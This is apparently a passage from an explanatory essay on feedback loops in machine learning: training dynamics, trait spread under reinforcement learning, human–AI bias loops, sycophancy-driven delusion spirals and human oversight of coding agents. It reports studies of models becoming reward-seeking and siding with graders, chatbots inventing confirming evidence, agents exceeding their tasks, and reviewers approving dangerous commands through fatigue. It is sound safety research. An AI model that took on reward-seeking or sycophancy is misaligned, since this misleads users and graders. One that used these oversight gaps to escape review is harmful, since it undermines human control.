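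Although the model never settles, its equilibrium equations hold exactly for the averages of y and x² over a full cycle, however large the swings are. Both ln x and y return to where they started, so their rates of change average zero. The rate of ln x is y, so the average of y is zero. The rate of y is α − βx²/2, so the average of x² is 2α/β. The equations don't hold for the average of x itself, which is below √(2α/β).

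### Solving for the oscillation or following it

The central flow of Cohen and colleagues relies on the fact that only the average of x² matters in the long run. It is a differential equation for the weights with the oscillation smoothed out:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared oscillation. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient flow, the usual continuous-time model of gradient descent. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further, which is 2α/β, as in the equilibrium above. In causal terms, choosing σ² this way means solving the fast loop and putting its solution into the equation for the slow movement of all the weights.

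For the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the path of the weights, while gradient flow drifted further and further from it after the sharpness reached the limit. The calculated σ² also matched the measured variance of the oscillation. The paper reports similar accuracy for other networks and for RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight.

The central flow also explains why the loss can rise during a successful run. The measured loss is roughly the loss at the center of the oscillation plus x²/η (0.4 in our example). The loss at the center falls steadily, and the ups and downs come from x²/η. According to Cohen and colleagues, traditional theory misses the causal structure of training. They argue that gradient descent converges because "an automatic negative feedback mechanism" keeps the sharpness small, not because the sharpness was already small.

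By construction, the central flow can't show the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the limit. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, therefore gives the oscillation its own equations, one for its direction and one for its size:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

The oscillation now takes time to respond to the sharpness S, and this delay produces the overshoot. Marion tested Edge Flow on four kinds of network and two loss functions, using small subsets of CIFAR-10, and compared it with the central flow only on a convolutional network. Both flows predicted the training loss well there, but only Edge Flow reproduced how the sharpness rose past 2/η and swung around it before settling. The timing of the swings was inaccurate because it is sensitive to numerical error.

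Because Edge Flow includes the delay, it can be used to find ways to prevent the loss spikes at this point. In a small network, Marion set a minimum size for the oscillation in the simulated flow. A larger minimum made the overshoot and the spike smaller, as in our calculation with 0.02 and 0.002, but the oscillation later reached the same size in every case. An equilibrium model would predict that the minimum has no effect. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction could bring the same benefit to large training runs, but hasn't tested this at scale.

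Berthier separates the processes by their speed. If the slope along the valley is proportional to a small number ε, the weights flip from side to side at every step, the cycle of sharpness and oscillation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε approaches zero, gradient descent approaches the central flow. The derivation is formal, meaning it matches terms of the same size without bounding the error, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

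This approach also shows whether the swings die out, which the eigenvalues cannot determine when their real part is zero. The outcome then depends on small terms that the simplified model omits. In the simple valley, the swings grow because gradient descent moves in steps. With our numbers, small swings grow by about 6% per cycle. If we make the valley lopsided by adding ½ζx³ to the loss, Berthier's formula implies that the swings shrink when ζ² is above 2/9. Real networks seem to behave like the lopsided valley. In the experiments of Damian and colleagues, the swings died out after a few cycles and the oscillation approached its equilibrium size. Berthier does not identify which property of neural networks causes this.

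The swings persist when the curvature reaches the limit in two directions at once, which happened after about 3,600 steps in the vision transformer. To stay at rest, the system would have to balance three quantities: the curvature in each direction and the term that mixes them. But an oscillation in two directions has only two components, and three equations in two unknowns generally have no solution. If the oscillation keeps changing direction, however, the averages of the two components' squares and of their product can vary separately and satisfy all three equations. So the central flow can still be accurate when the fast loop has no equilibrium. Berthier trained a small network in which the swings shrank at first, then grew and stayed larger once a second direction reached the limit.

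Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the central flow with their own rod flow, which represents two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Rod flow averages only over the flips from side to side, so it includes the cycle of sharpness and oscillation. Averaging over that cycle too gives the central flow. Regis and Chewi extend both flows to momentum methods and to Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight. They find that the flows track training through the point where it reaches the limit.

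Most of this work assumes that every step uses all the training data. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that training with small batches behaves similarly, but extending the central flow to small batches is an open problem. Damian and colleagues point out that the right definition of stability isn't clear in that setting. The extension would have to include the sampling noise from the single-weight example in the same equations as the oscillation.

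### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is also a loop, because the model's current behavior determines which answers the grader scores. But the equilibrium of this loop is often a poor guide to the model the developer gets.

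Suppose a model answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options, and each question comes with a hint from the user that is right 60% of the time. The model can work out the answer (average reward 1), follow the hint (0.6) or guess (0.25). A simple model of training is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

p′ = p(r − r̄),

where p is the share of answers that use a strategy, r is the strategy's reward and r̄ is the current average reward. Strategies that do better than average spread. Its solution makes each share proportional to its starting value times e^(rt). With invented starting shares of 0.1%, 10% and 89.9%, this gives:

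| Training time | Works it out | Follows the hint | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 59% |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| 15 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

The only stable equilibrium is a model that works out every answer, but a developer who stops training at time 10 gets a model that follows the hint more than half the time. Using random hints instead would leave the equilibrium unchanged but reduce hint-following at time 10 to about 4%. If working out the answer started at a share of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would overtake hint-following at about time 29 instead of 12.

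*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation similar to the replicator equation for groups of learning agents, though not for language models. In that paper, a strategy's reward results from how the agents behave and what they remember, whereas in our example it is an input. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on the starting point, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

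A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, also from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a score s for the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average score T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

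The covariance is the effect of selection. The other term measures how the score of a given answer changes. It is zero for traits that we can read from the text, since a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents them.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers but only 30% of the wrong ones sound confident. Overall, 42% sound confident. An update that rewards only correctness raises the share of correct answers to 46%, so ω is 1.15 for correct answers and 0.9 for wrong ones. The covariance is

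0.4 × 1.15 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.42 = 0.018,

and the share of confident answers rises to 43.8%. If training continued in the same way until every answer was correct, it would reach 60%. A model that is always correct and never sounds confident would be just as much of an equilibrium, because the reward is the same. As with the two substances in the flask, the starting point determines which end state we get.

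Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The trait rose when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality and fell when it correlated negatively, even though the reward function was the same. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by how much changing a wrong hint changed the model's answers. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

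The Price equation is true by definition, and calculating ω requires the updated model. This match therefore shows only that a few hundred sampled questions are enough to estimate the covariance, not that anyone could have predicted the change before training. To forecast several updates ahead, we would also need to know how the covariance changes.

Regularities in how weights change might make training easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that the change in this direction is close to linear throughout training. Across 8 models and 7 training methods, the researchers could extrapolate from early checkpoints, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the performance. Traits can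 still change nonlinearly. In the hint example, the logarithm of the ratio between any two strategies' shares changes at a constant rate, yet hint-following rises to 57% and then disappears. Extrapolating its share from times 0 and 5 would give badly wrong predictions for the later part of the run.

Reward-seeking is a trait of particular concern. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to be. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. A rough calculation with the replicator equation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a habit that works on only one task starts at 10%, reward-seeking starts at 0.01%, and both earn 1 more than any other strategy. After 12 units of training on that task, the habit is still 1,000 times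 as common as reward-seeking, because both grow at the same rate. If the 12 units are instead spread evenly over ten tasks that each require a different habit, each habit grows for only 1.2 units, while reward-seeking grows for all 12 and ends up about 49 times as common as any one habit.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training setups. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. They aim to find the pressures behind harmful traits so that developers can change the training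 itself.

Whether reward-seeking increases during training seems to depend on the model. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in their starting points and their training, and in the toy models either difference could be enough to change the result.

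## People and AI systems that shift each other's judgements

An AI system that learns from people's answers can pick up their biases and pass them on to its users, whose answers may train the next version. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied the steps of this process in experiments with 1,401 participants.

### From people to an AI to other people

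In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 pictures, each showing 12 faces for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the pictures were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new pictures. The network classified 65.3% of them as "more sad", so its bias was about five times as large.

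The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a person's answer can't be predicted from the picture, the network makes fewer errors by choosing the more common answer. The researchers tested this explanation with artificial answers. After training on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", the network had a bias of 3 points. After training on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points.

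A new group of 50 people first judged 150 pictures alone and showed no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last and averaged 56.3%. People had therefore learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

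For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new pictures. Their share of "more sad" answers was 54.8%, not significantly different from the first group's. Two further groups saw answers with a false label:

| Source of the answers | Label | How often people switched after a disagreement | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
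|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | human | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | human | 11% | no significant rise (51.5% on average) |

The AI had more influence than people did, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people responded differently to answers labelled as AI.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After viewing these images, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% beforehand. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase.

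Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but their experiment doesn't complete it. The first group's answers trained the network, and the network influenced a second group, but nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. The graph is a chain, h₁ → m → h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two groups' biases and m is the AI's bias. Because the graph is acyclic, it requires no assumption about an equilibrium.

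A loop gain calculated from these two steps is unreliable. The network multiplied the bias by 5, and people's bias rose by 6.4 points in response to an AI bias of 15.3, or 0.42 points per point of AI bias. The product is 2.1, which would mean that the bias grows every round. But the factor of 5 is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the first group's bias runs from about 1 to 6 points. It also depends on the noise in people's answers. If people who had learned the AI's bias answered more consistently, a network trained on their answers would amplify the bias less.

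### Closing the loop

Suppose that the same people keep using the AI and that its developer keeps retraining it on their answers. With coefficients invented for illustration, and both biases in percentage points, the model is

```
h = 2 + 0.3m     people's bias
m = 1.5h         the AI's bias
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h = 2 + 0.45h, so h = 2/0.55 = 3.64 and m = 5.45. The loop gain is 0.45. People who start with a bias of 2 produce an AI with a bias of 3, which raises their own bias to 2.9. The next two rounds raise it to 3.31 and then 3.49. An experiment that stopped after one pass, as the one with the faces did, would measure a rise of 0.9 points, while the full loop produces a rise of 1.64.

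The equilibrium model lets us compare several ways of reducing the bias:

| What someone does | People's bias | AI's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.64 | 5.45 |
| Keeps the AI unbiased, do(m = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Subtracts 2 points from the AI's bias at every retraining | 2.55 | 1.82 |
| Halves the bias people have on their own | 1.82 | 2.73 |
| Makes people half as responsive to the AI | 2.58 | 3.87 |

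The developer has to maintain the correction. If they remove the AI's bias once and then resume ordinary retraining, both biases return to their old values.

Now suppose that the AI multiplies people's bias by 5, as the network did. The loop gain is then 1.5, and h = 2 + 1.5h has the unique solution h = −4, with m = −20. Since do(m = 0) still gives h = 2, this solution wrongly implies that making the AI unbiased would make people more inclined to answer "more sad". As in the market with the nearly exhausted forest, the process never reaches the solution. People's bias rises from 2 to 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and stops rising only when the AI answers "more sad" every time. The AI's bias is then 50 points, the largest possible in this task, and people's bias is 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.

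A stability condition also appears in a model by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One language model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement, the language model combines the users' beliefs, and the users treat its output as independent evidence. Because that output already contains their own beliefs, they count the same evidence again and again. If the language model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and users give its output a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false value when

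(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Confidence then multiplies from round to round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence, so later measurements never correct the errors in the first few. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so a large N doesn't automatically meet it. They also looked for signs of such a loop in real chat data and found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after releases of new GPT versions, but in some cases diversity increased.

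### Measuring both directions

To fit the linear loop, researchers would need to measure:

- people's bias before they use the AI, which gives the constant 2;
- people's bias after they see AI answers whose bias the researchers set at random, at several levels, which gives the coefficient 0.3 and shows whether it is constant;
- the AI's bias after training on answers with different amounts of bias and noise, which gives the coefficient 1.5;
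- both biases over several rounds of use and retraining, which shows whether the loop settles and how fast.

Glickman and Sharot carried out part of the second measurement in a different task, where 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. They programmed the "AI" themselves and made one version's estimates 25 points too high on average, which is the intervention do(m = 25). People's own estimates were then 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at baseline, so the coefficient is about 0.08. In a follow-up with five blocks, the average bias was 5.0 points, or about 0.2 per point of AI bias. It was still rising from block to block, so a short experiment can underestimate the settled effect.

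Another version of the AI was always correct and reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The linear loop can't represent this benefit because an unbiased AI has the same effect in it as no AI. Self-reports can't replace measurements of the AI's influence, because people thought the accurate version had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

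Without randomization, the loop alone distorts a regression, as in the firewood market. If people's bias and the AI's bias vary across topics because of independent disturbances with equal variance, regressing h on m gives a slope of 0.55 instead of 0.3. Latent confounders add to the distortion. Some topics are hard for both people and AI systems, so both make the same mistakes. A user's prior beliefs affect both what they believe afterwards and what they ask, and therefore what the AI answers.

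People also choose whether and how much to use an AI. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a four-week randomized trial with 981 participants, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than the reverse.

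*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to estimate how much people and chatbots influence each other. Nineteen people, many of whom felt that chatbots had harmed them, donated 390,447 messages, and a language model marked the messages that endorsed a delusion. In the paper's statistical model, each marked message raises the odds that later messages from either side also endorse a delusion, though this effect fades over time.

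| Path | Initial strength (log-odds scale) | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages made the largest average contribution, equivalent to tripling the odds of another delusional message. This model is a graph unrolled over time. A cyclic graph of equilibrium values would not show the chatbot's effect on itself, just as equilibrium data do not show whether a gene regulates itself.

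The model fit the data much worse when the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user. This is evidence that the chatbot influenced the user, but a confounder could produce the same result. For example, if a conversation drifts towards mystical physics, the chatbot may endorse a delusion one message before the user does without causing the user to endorse it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An experiment that manipulated the chatbot's replies could solve it, but they consider that unethical. The estimates may also not apply to other users, because all 19 people in the study had gone through severe delusional episodes.

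### Answers that depend on the user's opinion

In the linear loop, each additional point of AI bias has the same effect on people, but real responses can be nonlinear. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A coefficient measured at moderate bias would then be too large for extreme bias, and the loop might settle even when a linear model predicts endless growth.

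The linear loop also assumes that the AI changes only when its developer retrains it. But many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Their answers depend on what the user has just said, so a loop can form within a single conversation.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a number puzzle to test the effect of sycophantic answers. They told 557 participants that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the rule.

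| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Participants given random sequences did best. In causal terms, random sequences are an intervention that removes the arrow from the participant's guess to the chatbot's answer. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't statistically significant, but the difference in confidence was large. Part of the drop in confidence with random sequences may reflect who stayed to the end, since 16% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of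 the confirming group.

Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational user would be misled if they didn't know that the chatbot chose its examples to fit their guess. Suppose a user gives the true rule a probability of 40% and a false rule 60%. Examples are either red or blue, and 80% are red under the true rule but only 20% under the false one. The user states one of the two rules, choosing each with the probability they give it, and the chatbot produces an example that is typical of that rule. The example is red with probability

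0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

A red example raises the user's belief in the true rule to 0.32/0.44 = 73%, and a blue one lowers it to 0.08/0.56 = 14%. The user's average belief is therefore 0.44 × 73% + 0.56 × 14% = 40%, the same as before the example. If the examples came from the real world, 80% would be red and the average belief would rise to 61%.

After many rounds with the sycophantic chatbot, 40% of such users are almost certain of the true rule and 60% are almost certain of the false one. An equilibrium equation for the average belief would only state that the average equals itself, just as the equation for a language model that trains only on its own text reduces to P = P. It wouldn't show that every user has become nearly certain.

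Sycophancy can also affect how people use AI later. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Its three experiments, with 2,405 participants, compared replies that approved of the user's behavior in a conflict with replies that disapproved. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

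They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. This suggests a slower loop, in which people return to sycophantic systems and rate them highly, and developers then train on those ratings. The experiments measured people's stated intention to return, but not whether they did or how their ratings changed later models. Each experiment compared only two kinds of reply, so we can't tell whether people respond linearly. Without a neutral version, we also don't know how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

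In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether participants believed a reply came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. In the face task, by contrast, the label made a difference. The effect of a label therefore seems to depend on the task, which is another reason not to reuse a coefficient from one setting in another.

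### Belief spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations with a rational user who starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user's odds change by a factor of 1.5. Twelve more replies for one side than for the other make the user 99% certain. When the chatbot always supported the stated opinion, even with invented evidence, half of the users became 99% certain of the false claim within 100 rounds, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial.

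Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence as often as the sycophantic one, but whose replies did not depend on the user's opinion. This removes the arrow from user to chatbot but keeps the false information. Some users still became certain of the false claim, but fewer than with the sycophantic chatbot at every rate of invented evidence. Both false evidence and the loop therefore contribute to the spirals.

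Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts lowered the risk but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select facts that supported the user. Warning users about sycophancy also lowered the risk. Among warned users, the risk rose with the share of sycophantic replies until the share reached about 60%, then fell because users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A linear model can't represent this rise and fall.

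Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe such a conversation with a single equation. Let H be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a delusional view, so H = 0 means 50%. If the user has no prior leaning towards either view,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H.

The constant a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how strongly the user responds to flattery. The constant r measures how readily the user changes their mind without the chatbot. Sinh H is close to H near zero but grows much faster farther from zero, which keeps beliefs from becoming infinitely strong.

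If a is below 2r, the user always returns to H = 0. If a is above 2r, there are two stable equilibria, as with the moody roommates. For example, with r = 0.5 and a = 2, the user ends up either 90% or 10% confident in the delusion, depending on which way they lean at first, however slightly. A linear approximation around zero would miss both of these equilibria.

Outside evidence against the delusion subtracts a constant from the right-hand side. At a strength of 0.5, it lowers a deluded user's confidence from 90% to 87%, and confidence returns to 90% when the evidence stops. At a strength of 1, the deluded equilibrium no longer exists, so the user moves to the other equilibrium and stays there after the evidence stops. The threshold is about 0.9, so two weak attempts at persuasion may have no lasting effect even when one strong attempt would succeed.

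These numbers are only illustrations, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the parameters rather than estimating them from real users. They suggest testing a chatbot by starting several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, some leaning slightly one way and some the other. A chatbot that supports opposite conclusions in these conversations may be sycophantic. Researchers could test whether people have two stable states by giving them strong evidence for a limited time and checking whether any change in their judgement lasts while they keep using the same chatbot.

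## Human checking of AI output: an oversight loop

Companies often have people check part of an AI system's output, which creates a deliberate feedback loop. When reviewers find more errors, the company checks more of the output, and the errors they find lead to fixes that make later errors rarer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the result. In its main example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees a wrong result overrides it at once, while a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, which may lead the hospital to restrict the tool. In a causal model, an intervention do(X = x) is a change from outside. The radiologist's override is not an intervention in this sense, because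 it is a reaction to the tool's output and so belongs to the loop's own equations.

### Why more checking goes with more failures

Suppose a team uses an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs code with little supervision. Let c be the number of checks per week and f the number of failures, both measured from their averages. With invented coefficients, the model is

```
c = 0.8f + u      checking
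f = −0.5c + v     failures
```

The disturbance u covers reasons for checking that have nothing to do with failures, such as how many reviewers are on holiday. The disturbance v covers whatever makes failures more common at a given level of checking, such as a worse version of the agent. The two are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The loop gain is −0.4, so the loop settles, and the solution is

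```
c = (u + 0.8v)/1.4
f = (v − 0.5u)/1.4
```

A regression of failures on checking then has the slope

Cov(c, f)/Var(c) = (0.8 × 4 − 0.5 × 1)/(1 + 0.64 × 4) = 2.7/3.56 = 0.76.

A manager who compared many such weeks would find 0.76 more failures for every extra check, although each check prevents half a failure. This is the same simultaneity bias as in the firewood market, but here it reverses the sign of the slope because bad versions of the agent change the amount of checking more than holidays do. If the variance of u were 16 instead of 1, the slope would be −0.26, which has the right sign but is only about half the size of the true effect, −0.5.

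To find the true effect, the manager can add extra checks in weeks chosen by lottery, which serves as an instrument, like the toll on the forest road. Each added check raises the total number of checks by only 0.71, because the team checks a little less as failures fall, and it lowers failures by 0.36. Dividing the change in failures by the change in total checks gives the true effect, −0.5 failures per check.

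Task difficulty can also be a latent confounder, because hard tasks lead to more failures and people check them more. If difficulty has a variance of 1 and enters both equations with a coefficient of 1, the regression slope falls from 0.76 to 0.53. Recording difficulty and controlling for it would bring the slope back to 0.76, further from the truth, because this removes the confounding but leaves the loop. The lottery still gives −0.5, as long as it is independent of difficulty.

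Factors other than difficulty could also make u and v correlated. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their level of oversight changes with risk, task importance, trust and time pressure. Time pressure probably reduces checking and increases failures, so the correlation could have either sign.

Sometimes the timing of the data removes the problem. If checking responds to last week's failures and v is drawn independently each week, this week's checks can't depend on this week's v, so a regression on weekly data gives a slope of −0.5 without any experiment. This can be seen in the unrolled graph but not in the cyclic one. But if a bad version of the agent stays in use for months, v persists, the loop reaches equilibrium for that v, and the slope returns to 0.76.

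### How people check agents in practice

The coefficient of 0.8 in the checking equation is based on the assumption that people notice failures and respond to them. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires reviewers to have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have both the authority and a practical way to act. If any of these is missing, the coefficient moves towards zero.

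Many agents ask for permission before they act, but the people they ask often miss problems. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an agent's actions accepted 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task. In a test by Anthropic, according to the software vendor Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%), while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the test when it was making automated approval the default in its coding agent, but the drop within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

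Figures from everyday use are more ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could mean they have stopped reading, or that nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic considers most of them routine. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax, so they seem to read some things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with people's files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 the approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

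Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. Reviewers get tired of approving, tend to accept even a system's wrong suggestions, and lose skills they no longer practice. They connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

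However, people may also check less because they have seen few failures, in which case the loop follows the first equation. If the agent gets worse, someone who relaxed because of its good record will start checking again, but someone who is exhausted or out of practice may not.

There is evidence for both. The fall from 17% to 5% happened while dangerous commands kept coming, which points to fatigue. But an earlier Anthropic study, reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found a different pattern over months of use. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in. A model with a single variable for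 checking would show either a decline or an increase, depending on whether the researcher measured approvals or interruptions.

### Limits of the linear loop

The linear loop assumes that each additional check does as much good as the last. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets tired. A guard program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and passes the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability at review number ℓ is

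r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th on. When the guard sent the reviewer every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. The fewest got through, 42%, when it sent only 64% of actions. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything. Beyond the best share, sending more actions for review lets more dangerous ones through, so the effect of checking has the opposite sign from our −0.5.

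Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. The result also depends on the order of the queue. In this formula, a review can affect only later reviews, so adding harmless actions after the riskiest ones could do no damage. Harmless actions do damage when they use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. Agents act in real time, so nobody can sort a whole day's actions in advance, but a team could hold back the less urgent ones.

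Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions as safe, and the pragmatic one 87. These reviewers were simulated, but real teams with different standards could also report very different numbers of failures for the same agent.

People may respond to failures only above some threshold. Suppose a team adds three checks when failures are more than 2 above average, and none otherwise. If v is 2.5, failures without extra checks are 2.5 above average, so the team adds the checks. Failures then fall to 1 above average, so the team removes them. No pair of values for failures and checks satisfies both equations, as with the hospital alarm that nobody could calibrate. This happens whenever v is between 2 and 3.5, which is about 12% of the time if v is normally distributed with a variance of 4. A real team would alternate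 between strict and relaxed weeks, which only an unrolled graph could describe.

Delays can also prevent the loop from settling. Each week, a manager might add 0.8 checks for every failure above average and remove 0.8 for every failure below it, keeping the changes from earlier weeks. Like the heater with integral action, this rule has an equilibrium where failures are exactly average. If a worse agent raises v by 1, the new equilibrium has 2 more checks and the same number of failures. The equilibrium equations don't depend on the delay, but the loop settles after some swings if checks take three weeks to affect failures, while the swings grow if they take four.

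So far f has meant all failures, but a company sees only those that someone finds. Suppose there are 100 failures per 1,000 tasks when nobody checks, and checking a share s of the tasks lowers this to 100 − 50s. Suppose also that every check of a failed task finds the failure. If the company checks 20% of tasks, there are 90 failures and it finds 18. If it checks 40%, there are 80 and it finds 32. Even a randomised trial that counted only the failures found would therefore appear to show that checking increases failures.

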